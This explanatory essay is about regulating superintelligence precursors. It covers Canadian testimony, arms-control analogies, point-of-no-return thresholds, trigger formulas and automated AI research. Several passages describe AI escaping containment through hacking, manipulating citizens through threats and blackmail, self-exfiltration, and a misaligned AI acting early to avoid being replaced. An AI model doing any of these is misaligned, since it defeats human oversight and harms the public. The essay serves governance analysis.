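# AI capabilities that signal a point of no return and dual-use precursors to superintelligence: how to tell them apart and how to regulate each

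## What the distinction is and where it comes from

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all relevant cognitive tasks. Some researchers, campaigners and lawmakers want governments to stop anyone from building it. A law that covers only the finished system may apply too late, so much of the debate concerns the precursors of superintelligence, which are the resources, skills and research activities that contribute to building it.

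Some precursors to superintelligence may be indicators of a point of no return, meaning the time after which a given group, with given means, can no longer do much to prevent an outcome. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI with little human direction, may be one, because it could make superintelligence much harder to prevent once it works well. Dual-use precursors are those with substantial legitimate uses, such as data centres and hacking skill. Businesses rely on data centres, and security teams break into their own networks to find weaknesses before criminals do. Banning dual-use precursors would therefore do far more harm than banning something with no other use. A capability can be both dual-use and an indicator of a point of no return.

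Superintelligence has no settled legal meaning. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban that sets a lower threshold than the definition above. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would therefore cover a machine that only equals people at many tasks, even though such a machine would not be superintelligent under the stricter definition.

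### Precursors and dual use in arms control

Both terms come from the control of weapons. European Union law defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal. Exporters of listed items need an authorisation and must tell the authorities who will use the item, where and for what. The law therefore mostly licenses these items rather than banning them. It also covers a lot of harmless trade. SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, gives the software in self-driving cars as an example.

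The word "precursor" comes from chemical weapons control. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a precursor as any reactant that takes part, at any stage, in producing a toxic chemical, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the OPCW, the body that enforces the convention. Chlorine was used as a weapon in the First World War and is an ingredient in many commercial products today. Under the convention, a precursor or a toxic chemical such as chlorine counts as a weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

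Biological weapons control works in much the same way. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention*). A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine, but keeping the same microbe in a military stockpile is illegal. This approach needs people to notice what their work could do, and WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) warns that many life scientists may not.

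The distinction people now draw for AI most closely resembles the one between two lists kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. Its Trigger List covers equipment made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Its other list, according to the group's *What is the difference between the Part 1 and Part 2 Guidelines?*, covers items that could make a major contribution to a bomb but also have ordinary industrial uses.

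Until the early 1990s the group controlled only the specialised equipment. It added the dual-use list after one member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was found to have been running a secret weapons programme. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, much of that programme consisted of buying uncontrolled dual-use goods and using them to build items on the Trigger List. Controls on the specialised equipment had failed because general-purpose equipment could produce it, and automated AI research raises the same difficulty.

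### The testimony in Ottawa

On 1 December 2025, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour applied this vocabulary to superintelligence while testifying before the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons. Leahy was chief executive of Conjecture, an AI safety research firm, and Alfour was its co-founder and chief technology officer. The House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025) is the official record, and openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* (2025) adds the speakers' names.

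Alfour and Leahy both campaign for a ban. They told the committee about their ties to ControlAI, a non-profit that Alfour helped to found and that Leahy was then advising. ControlAI's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI, and its chief executive, Miotti (2026), makes the same demand of governments in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Alfour and Leahy's testimony offered a way of sorting precursors and some reasons for it, but no measurements.

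Alfour proposed treating superintelligence as governments treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, by prohibiting development programmes outright and regulating the precursors. He divided the precursors by their other uses. Some are also useful outside AI research. Data centres are economically valuable as well as critical to building superintelligence. Hacking gives a country military advantages, but it could also let an AI "break containment", meaning escape the computers and restrictions its developers use to contain it. Other precursors have their applications within AI research itself. His example was a system that can advance AI research autonomously, without human oversight, and so might start a feedback loop in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

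Linda Lapointe, a Liberal member, asked Alfour what exactly he would measure. He answered that AI had already passed the dangerous limits for persuasion and hacking. If the aim had been to keep AI systems from becoming good at hacking, he said, "that is already lost", and evaluators could now only track how far past human level the systems were going. For AI development, he suggested measuring how few humans it needs. As that number falls, AI may reach a point where it improves faster than anyone can follow.

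The proposal is attractive because it directly measures how much research depends on people, and those people are the ones who could notice a problem and stop the work. But a headcount can overstate this dependence. A company might keep a large staff whose work no longer limits the pace of research, or hire more researchers while each of them directs many more machines. Alfour did not say what number should prompt a government to act.

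Later in the openparliament.ca transcript, Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois asked how anyone could restrict precursors at all. Alfour listed hardware, such as data centres and the supply chain for AI chips, and software, including AI systems and their "scaffolding", the programs around a model that let it use tools and carry out long tasks. He called the category a moving target because superintelligence gets easier to build with time, so more things become precursors to it. For now, he favoured preventing research programmes that aim at superintelligence, limiting the open release of models (nobody can take a released model back) and fitting every data centre with a kill switch.

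Leahy argued that the two of them put so much weight on precursors because the first superintelligent system might go unrecognised for some time after its creation, so a government that waits to see one would act too late. He also conceded that the arms-control analogy is imperfect. Uranium ore is bulky, and centrifuges are hard to build and hide. Data centres are somewhat visible too, but openly released models are not, and export controls on software have a poor record. Quantity can also indicate purpose under the chemical and biological conventions, since nobody needs tonnes of a nerve agent for medical research, but a single copy of an AI model can be used for both hospital work and burglary.

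The committee's next witness, Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who advises companies on AI risk, wanted rules that depend on how and where AI is used, as in Britain and Singapore, rather than the same controls for every use. She accepted that autonomous systems call for more vigilance than tools do. When a member suggested that superintelligence would still be developed if other governments did not align, she agreed that her approach would not necessarily stop it. Her position and Alfour's have different aims. Rules on use can limit the harm from systems that people still control, and Alfour would also handle current AI this way, with strong liability for the companies that make it. But such rules do little about a system that is dangerous simply because it exists.

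In 2026 the two witnesses, Leahy and Alfour, set out the difference between superintelligence and its precursors in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a statement on ControlAI's website. They describe superintelligence as systems powerful enough to outsmart and outcompete humanity, and its precursors as all the "tools, technologies, techniques, equipment and resources" critical to developing it. They count compute (the computing capacity used to train or run AI) and existing AI systems as precursors, and point out that these already have many uses. Armies use them in war, AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has brought breakthroughs in biology, and most software development now involves AI. Leahy and Alfour would prohibit superintelligence, and regulate and monitor its precursors, through agreements that bind many countries.

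This definition is very broad. If every AI system in circulation is a precursor, a regulator cannot use the term alone to decide where to start.

### Two axes

Alfour divides precursors by what else they are good for. A regulator also needs to know how much a capability reduces the ability to prevent superintelligence, and a capability with many other uses may reduce it a lot or a little. Chemical arms control already uses two similar criteria. Under the guidelines in OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, Schedule 1 is for chemicals that pose a high risk to the Chemical Weapons Convention and have "little or no use" for permitted purposes, while Schedule 3 is for chemicals that pose a risk but that industry may produce in large commercial quantities.

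The table below applies both questions to five AI precursors. Its rows concern losing the ability to prevent superintelligence, not how much each precursor contributes to building it.

| | Large legitimate use | Little legitimate use of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Greatly reduces the ability to prevent superintelligence | Hacking: defenders rely on it, and an AI could use it to escape control. Persuasion: teachers and campaigners use it, and an AI could turn it on the people who would have to impose a ban. | Automated AI research without human oversight: it could set off a loop that outruns any response. |
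| Reduces it less | Compute: the economy depends on it, and governments can find it and switch it off. Weapons knowledge: it overlaps with medicine and industry, and it does little to advance AI. | None of the five. A recipe for one particular nerve agent would come close. |

The rows need that definition because of cases like compute, which contributes enormously to superintelligence but is also the best means of preventing it. Under the treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and verify the cap by tracking AI chips. Leahy himself told a Canadian Senate committee that he does not advocate slowing the construction of data centres (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026).

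Compute may become less useful as a point of control. Leahy told the House committee that an employee of a large technology company had said nobody there knew where all its servers were. This is only an anecdote, but a kill switch would be harder to use if a company couldn't locate all its servers. Better algorithms are the larger problem. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to develop, while training an equivalent now costs about $73, nearly 600 times less. If efficiency keeps improving at this rate, the chips already installed might one day be enough to build superintelligence, and compute would move into the upper row.

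Weapons knowledge is in the table's lower row because an AI that helps someone make a pathogen could kill a great many people without bringing superintelligence any closer. Such weapons could still contribute indirectly, since a state or an AI system that had them could deter anyone who wanted to shut its project down. The case for regulating this knowledge is strong, mainly because of the harm the weapons themselves could do.

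Persuasion is the hardest capability to classify. When a senator asked how an AI could gain political control in a democracy, Leahy described a system as capable as a top intelligence officer, copied a million times, with one copy assigned to work on each citizen through promises, fake media, threats and blackmail. If this were possible, it would directly undermine prevention, because a ban needs support from voters and legislators. But Leahy offered no experimental evidence for the scenario. Manipulation on that scale also has much less legitimate use than ordinary persuasion, so the classification depends on how broadly one defines the capability.

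Automated AI research is the capability that most clearly belongs in the upper row, and people outside the campaign for a ban share the concern about it. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" it through international coordination. Whether automated AI research belongs in the right-hand column is less certain. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) links it to general software engineering skill. Projecting the trend at the time, the paper suggested that by early 2027 AI agents might complete programming tasks that take a human expert a full working week, and that companies would have strong reasons to use such agents to automate their own work.

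So the skill itself has a vast legitimate market, but the closed loop, in which AI improves AI without supervision, has little use outside AI development. This is the nuclear suppliers' problem again, because an actor with good general-purpose programming agents may be able to assemble the loop from parts that no rule covers. Even Scher (2025), who advocates a halt and proposes a treaty to restrict research in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges how hard it is to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

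Hacking scores high on both axes, so the two categories overlap here. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary who appeared alongside Leahy at the Senate of Canada, called AI both an existential threat to cybersecurity and part of the solution. The same skill serves attack and defense, since anyone who finds a flaw in a program can exploit it or repair it. A ban on AI that can hack would take a tool away from defenders and, on Alfour's account, would come too late anyway. Leaving the capability unregulated would let the means of escaping containment keep improving. Intermediate options include rules about who may use the strongest systems and tests of whether a developer's containment would hold against the model inside it.

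## What counts as a point of no return, and how it could be detected in advance

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people planning around an AI takeover should take as their deadline the day when those working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it much, rather than the later day when an AI holds political power. That deadline could fall years before milestones such as the world economy doubling in four years or someone deploying a superhuman AI. The subject often came up in discussions of careers, since anyone who expects a takeover soon should avoid plans that take many years to pay off. Kokotajlo quoted the philosopher Toby Ord making a similar point about climate change, where the effects come so late that the chance to prevent them may have gone long before anyone feels them.

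Kokotajlo gave examples of how it could be too late while people still appear to be in charge. In one, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals people intend), and rivals will soon have their own. There isn't enough time to convince the rivals of the danger, so they will deploy unaligned agents, which only another unaligned agent would be strong enough to oppose. The agents' conquest might take years, but people would already be unable to stop it.

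Another example involves only weak, narrow AI systems, which spread through the economy. Their abilities improve faster than the techniques for making them safe, and they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. Kokotajlo also imagined AI that is unimpressive at everything except persuasion. Factions use it to dominate public attention, and they have more money and data than safety advocates do. Debate becomes so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

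A test of one system's abilities might reveal the risk from a confined agent, but it would reveal much less about lobbying or the state of public debate. Capability indicators can therefore cover only some of the ways people might lose control.

### A point for whom, and with what means

The main objection came from a commenter on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. The commenter agreed that the time to prevent something comes before it happens, but argued that a point of no return isn't a fact about the world because it exists only relative to a class of interventions.

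A 1-kilogram ball is in free fall, and a net can stop it only if its momentum (mass times velocity) is below some limit X. The comment states the limit as a force, but the calculation works for momentum. Gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to the ball's speed every second, so after t seconds its momentum is 9.8t, and it reaches the net's limit at t = X/9.8 seconds. If X is 19.6, the net can no longer stop the ball after two seconds. If the ball starts 78.4 metres up, it lands after four seconds, and a net with twice the limit could catch it at any moment before then, so there would be no point of no return. Because the point of no return depends on the net's strength, it makes no sense to calculate it first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

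The point of no return also depends on which outcome is at stake. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that Kokotajlo now runs, called for delaying superintelligence to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group's researchers think people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it. On that view, the point of no return for preventing superintelligence altogether has either passed or never existed, while the one for delaying it until 2040 still lies ahead. Campaigners for a permanent ban would disagree about the first of these points and would need a different indicator.

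The reader also doubted that humanity's influence ever disappears at an identifiable moment. A pessimist could say that some of it was lost when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't devote himself to alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. A takeover would be a physical event with a date, but influence would be lost through a long series of missed opportunities, and it would be surprising if that loss could be pinned to a single day.

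Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this, but replied that his essay had defined the point of no return for a "we", meaning a group that has some influence over the future now. He measured the loss against that current influence, so influence that people lost long ago doesn't count, and the point comes when what little remains "mostly dries up". His essay had also allowed that control might be lost over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. The critic thought the essay should have started from this possibility instead of treating it as an afterthought.

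Another participant in the comments defended the idea as a toy model. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, there is a last moment at which a bomb could still deflect it, well before the impact. They added that "could" needs limits. If it covers everything physically possible, there is never a point of no return, because somebody could always happen to type out the code for a friendly superintelligence.

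The critic seems right about the concept, so a regulator would have to name the group, its means and the outcome before choosing an indicator. Gradual loss is less of an obstacle. A bridge weakens a little every year, and engineers still pick a load at which to close it. A government could likewise decide that it must act before the chance of a ban working falls below, say, one half. The harder problem is that nobody knows how to measure that chance, and it can also rise, for example if inspectors learn to check what AI chips are doing.

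### Hard and soft points of no return

Gabriel Alfour, one of the two witnesses in Ottawa, distinguished two points of no return in his 2025 essay *AI Timelines and Points of No Return*. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to stop humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when people no longer want to turn them off, for instance because economies, armed forces or romantic relationships depend on them. Alfour believes that people underrate the soft point, that it is about as irreversible as the hard one, and that it will quite likely come first.

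The hard and soft points call for different evidence. Tests of whether a model can hack or copy itself to other machines bear on the hard point. Evidence for the soft point would include how much a country would lose if it switched off its AI systems for a month, and who would fight the decision. One reader of the essay gave a small example: OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers because the public liked it. This is weak evidence about what a government would do in an emergency, since a company has a strong incentive to give its customers what they want. But hardly anyone's livelihood depended on GPT-4o, so switching off systems that people rely on for their work might meet more resistance.

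One reader objected that "no return" is an odd term because political will fluctuates. It may be absent now, return after a few years and vanish again. The reader suggested that a Chinese leader might decide that superintelligence has to be stopped and order a study of how to do it. In a democracy, voters who had lost their jobs to AI might elect a government hostile to it, although the reader conceded that four years between elections is a very long time at the current pace of progress.

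Alfour answered that he had expressed himself badly. He meant a situation in which "everything is so captive" that no independent will to govern remains, which is worse than a government that doesn't want regulation this year. This narrower definition answers the objection but is harder to apply, because from the outside a government that doesn't want to act looks much like one that no longer can, at least until somebody tries to act.

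A temporary loss of will can also be a point of no return. If public opinion needs five years to swing back and the hard point is three years away, the change will come too late. So the soft point matters most when the hard point is close, and a regulator would need to estimate both.

Alfour thinks we have already passed some smaller points of no return. He argues that it was once conceivable for a single G20 country to prioritize banning superintelligence and its precursors, or for a Western country to lead a collective fight against the big technology companies. His critic thinks both are still quite conceivable. Testing AI models would not settle this disagreement, because it is about politics.

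A different reader placed the point of no return at the moment when even the people in power can no longer find out that an AI is misaligned, or can no longer act on what they find. The reader's example came from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in 2025, in which a fictional AI called Agent-4 comes under suspicion. The reader put the point of no return in the ending where Agent-4's overseers clear it. If nobody had suspected Agent-4, the point would have come earlier, with decisions such as using too little computing power for alignment checks. If that is right, a point of no return could be an ordinary decision about computing power that nobody notices at the time.

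### How much warning to expect

Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on *AI 2027*, combines elements of the hard and soft points in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines the point of no return as the time when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. The AI might be able to eliminate humanity immediately, or it might control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to leave the path to that outcome.

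Alexander's point would probably come later than Kokotajlo's, because a group of safety advocates can lose its influence while humanity as a whole could still, in principle, fight back. Crossing it also doesn't determine what happens next, because the AI may not want to harm anyone. Alexander puts the chance that the first AIs to cross it will want to eliminate the human population at 20%, or 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encourage.

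Alexander estimates how long after artificial general intelligence (AGI) the point of no return would come, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than 3 years, a 50% chance that it is less than 10 and a 75% chance that it is less than 50. He calls these figures a "hand-wavey" attempt to combine his other estimates. The gap would be shorter if AI became superhumanly persuasive early on and could talk people out of stopping it, and longer if AI spread slowly through the economy. The range is too wide to set a deadline, which is a good reason to look for something measurable.

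One alternative is to wait for a disaster that frightens people into acting. Alexander defines a "warning shot" as an AI-related disaster or near-disaster that scares people about AI as much as the September 11 attacks scared them about terrorism. He thinks there is a 50% chance of one before the point of no return. A misaligned AI might be capable enough to do something horrible but too foolish to wait until nobody could catch it. Even a rational AI might act despite poor odds of success if it expected its developers to replace it soon.

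However, people will probably be slow to give AI control of dangerous systems, and by the time they do, it may be clever enough to wait for a better opportunity. If the only failures are small ones, such as a crashed self-driving car, companies and newspapers can dismiss them as ordinary bugs. On Alexander's numbers, a policy of waiting for a warning shot would therefore have at best even odds of getting one in time, and the warning could still leave too little time to act.

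### Where to set the trigger

An indicator has to give enough warning for somebody to do something. Evaluators must detect the capability and confirm the result, a government must decide what to do, and inspectors must enforce the decision. Suppose all this takes R months, while the measure of capability doubles every d months. The measure will double R/d times before the response takes effect, so the alarm has to go off at:

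trigger level = danger level × 2^(−R/d)

In an example with invented numbers, confirming the result takes 2 months, deciding takes 6 and enforcement takes 4, for a total of 12. If the measure doubles every 4 months, it doubles three times during the response, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of the danger level. If it doubles every 2 months, it doubles six times, and the trigger must be set at one sixty-fourth. Doubling the speed of progress squares the fraction, so a trigger that looked cautious can quickly become too late to help.

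We can put real estimates of doubling times into the formula. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take human experts. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project published revised estimates of how fast time horizons were growing. The earlier median doubling time was 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 4 months and his colleague Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5, partly because new models had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024.

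The table applies these figures to a 12-month response, assuming that danger begins when AI can complete 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work. This threshold is arbitrary and is used only to make the fractions concrete.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 12 months | Trigger as a share of the danger level | Trigger in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months (earlier median) | 2.2 | 22% | 35 |
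| 4.5 months (Lifland) | 2.7 | 16% | 25 |
| 4 months (Kokotajlo) | 3 | 12.5% | 20 |
| 2 months (invented) | 6 | 1.6% | 2.5 |

Kokotajlo's revision alone would move the trigger from 35 hours to 20. A law that set the trigger at 35 hours would have been out of date as soon as the estimate changed, so it might be better for a law to fix the amount of warning time and let a regulator recalculate the trigger.

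Even then, the growth rate may change after the measure crosses the trigger. Suppose the measure has been doubling every 4 months and starts doubling every 2 just as it crosses, perhaps because AI has begun to accelerate AI research. The three remaining doublings then take 6 months instead of 12, and the measure reaches the dangerous level when the response is only half finished. This makes it hard to set a trigger for automated research, because the capability itself could shorten the warning.

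Gaps between tests also use up time. If evaluators test every 3 months, a system could cross the trigger the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. The regulator therefore has to plan for 15 months instead of 12, which lowers the trigger from 1/8 to about 1/13, or from 1/64 to about 1/181 if the measure doubles every 2 months.

### Misses

A miss occurs when the danger arrives before the alarm, or so soon after it that nobody can respond. The simplest cause is a test that underestimates the model. Alfour believes this happens consistently, because engineers keep finding ways to get more out of existing models through better prompts, further training and better scaffolding. To measure a model's full abilities today, evaluators would have to be better at finding these improvements than the engineers of the next two, five or ten years.

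According to the formula, if the doubling time is 4 months, a test that picks up only half of what a model can do shortens the 12 months of warning by 4 months, and a test that picks up one eighth leaves no warning at all. Setting the danger level two or eight times too high has the same effect, and for most capabilities nobody knows the danger level to within a factor of eight. Models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public pose another problem. Someone could push one of them past the trigger years after its release by writing better software around it, and this wouldn't prompt a new test because no new model would have been trained.

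Alfour thinks evaluators create unwarranted confidence when they fail to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and help the industry build more capable systems when they succeed in public. Evaluators could avoid some of this by sharing their methods only with a regulator, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the results. Evaluators could still miss dangerous abilities, which is a reason to set the trigger below the level the formula gives, though a larger margin makes false alarms more likely.

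### False alarms

A false alarm occurs when a harmless system crosses the trigger and the government acts on it. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 1 in 100 systems is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 systems, it would flag 90 dangerous ones and 495 harmless ones. Only about 15% of the alarms would be real, even though the test is fairly good.

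Whether a 15% chance that an alarm is real justifies acting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, and the response works, then acting is worthwhile when p times the harm from ignoring a real alarm is greater than (1 − p) times the harm from acting on a false one. Suppose ignoring a real alarm does 100 units of harm. If a capability has little use outside AI development, and stopping it wrongly does 1 unit of harm, the threshold for acting is about 1%, so the government should act on a 15% chance. If businesses everywhere rely on the capability, and stopping it wrongly does 25 units of harm, the threshold is 20%, and a 15% chance isn't enough.

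Dual use affects how much harm a wrongful halt would do. Wrongly halting a closed loop of AI research would mostly delay the developers, although the public would also wait longer for anything the research might have produced. Wrongly halting AI that finds security flaws would do far more harm, because attackers would keep using whatever they already had. Legitimate uses don't make a capability any safer, but they do mean that a regulator needs better evidence or a milder response.

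Someone who thinks a miss could mean human extinction will say that 100 units is far too low. At 10,000 units, the break-even probability for the widely used capability falls to about 0.25%, and nearly any alarm would justify a halt. Much of the disagreement over precursors is probably about how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm, which better tests won't resolve. But false alarms also do harm that this calculation leaves out, since a government that shuts down useful products several times for nothing may find that nobody supports the next shutdown.

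Fast progress makes these problems worse because the trigger has to be set lower, at a level that ordinary products reach. In the table, an AI that can handle 20-hour tasks is already a valuable commercial tool. A trigger at 2.5 hours would cover software that does an afternoon's work, and banning that would be absurd. A regulator could attach less burdensome measures to the low trigger, such as reporting duties, stronger security and more frequent tests, and keep a halt for a higher one. The halt would then have to take effect quickly, because there would be less warning.

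This is a reason to do the slow work beforehand. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this "building the brakes", meaning that societies should make sure they can restrain AI if stronger evidence arrives that they need to. Suppose laws, inspectors and agreements were already in place and the response took 4 months instead of 12. With a doubling time of 4 months, the trigger would rise from one eighth of the danger level to one half, or from 20 hours to 80 in the example. With a doubling time of 2 months, it would rise from one sixty-fourth to one quarter, or from 2.5 hours to 40. With a higher trigger, the government could restrict far fewer useful systems and still act in time.

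The slowest part may be reaching agreement with other countries. Alexander gives a 15% chance that talks would produce a well-designed pause if the United States decided today to seek one with China. He gives a 40% chance that the two countries will agree on one sometime before the point of no return. He thinks such a pause could gain 20 to 50 years. He is less optimistic about a complete stop, because the technology will eventually be so advanced that small groups beyond either government's control could race ahead. A response that would work this year may therefore fail later, even if the same trigger starts it.

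## Automated AI research: arguments, models and measurements

Automated AI research is the leading candidate for an indicator of a point of no return because it could speed up the danger without speeding up the response. Laws, inspections and treaties move at the pace of the people who make them. AI progress has also depended on people so far, but if AI systems did the research themselves, each generation might arrive sooner than the last. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the far end of this trend recursive self-improvement, where an AI system autonomously designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable, but could come before most institutions are ready.

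*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* describes two ways automated AI research could leave governments behind. The first is what the paper calls adaptation lag. When it came out in 2025, the American and British AI institutes tested models only before public release, so they could have missed rapid improvement inside a company. The second is proliferation. An ordinary stolen model soon becomes outdated, but a thief could use one that can do AI research to build stronger models without hiring a team of scientists. A model that copied itself out of its developer's computers might do the same on its own. A ban enforced against a handful of companies would not reach the stolen copy or the escaped one.

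Automating AI research isn't itself a point of no return, since people who still control the chips can switch them off. It might not even speed up progress. IFP points out that new ideas could become so hard to find that full automation would only maintain the current rate. So a lot depends on how fast automated research would improve AI.

### A simple model of the loop

Software efficiency is how much AI capability developers get from a given amount of compute. Let r be the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the effort spent so far, so a field with 10,000 person-years of work behind it needs another 10,000 to double the total.

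Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort supplied each month doubles. But ideas also get harder to find, and the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

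Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 6 months, an invented figure.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 5 doublings (32 times the efficiency) | Time for 10 doublings (1,024 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 20 months | 26 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 60 months |
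| 0.7 | 1.35 | 59 months | 321 months |

With r = 1.5, all future doublings, however many there are, would take only 29 months in total. This is hyperbolic growth, and it can't literally happen. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, note that friction usually slows such growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where the curve would bend for AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

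A low r is less reassuring than the table suggests. Automation could cause a one-off jump in the speed of progress, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it ever had human ones. If the jump cut the first doubling from 6 months to 1, the first five doublings would take about 10 months even with r = 0.7. Each doubling would take longer than the last, but all five would still finish within the 12 months that the government takes to respond in the earlier lead-time example.

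### What the model leaves out, and what r might be

Researchers need chips to run experiments as well as time to think. Models often account for this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a formula from economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If thinking and experiment compute matter equally and the supply of experiment compute is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace of research by only the square root of 2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. For r = 1.5, this factor is 1.12, so the loop that sped up when compute was ignored now slows down. It would accelerate only if r were above 2.

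One counterargument is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If that compute falls as fast as efficiency rises, the same chips can run twice as many experiments after each doubling of efficiency, and the original result holds again. This seems plausible for small tests of an idea, but less so for ideas whose value can only be shown in the largest training runs. The main technical question in the debate over fast takeoff is probably how many ideas need runs that large.

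The model also holds hardware constant, although Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. More chips would make progress faster than the table shows, while limited data could make it slower. IFP raises the possibility that AI will keep improving where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, without getting much better at messier work. r should also fall, rather than stay constant, as software approaches the limits of efficiency.

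Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In a 2025 analysis for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers outcomes from a loop that dies out to one that ends within months.

The range is so wide because r depends on quantities that are hard to measure. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which software efficiency improved by 3 to 6 times a year, or 1.6 to 2.6 doublings. To get r, we divide those doublings by the number of times cumulative research effort doubled over the same year. That puts r between 1.6 and 2.6 if effort doubled once, but between 0.8 and 1.3 if it doubled twice. Nobody has a good count of effort, and it isn't clear what to count, since a company can hire more people, hire better ones or give them more chips. The historical record also comes from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of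 the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger experiments.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A regulator could measure whether AI progress is speeding up instead of relying on theory. METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons, tried this at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small news site, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

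METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

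METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". So Anthropic's progress may have doubled while people were still running the research process.

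The 1.9 figure depends on how it is calculated. Other reasonable choices gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, and METR has the same problem with public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

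The larger difficulty is that outsiders can't see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. METR was free to publish its top-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

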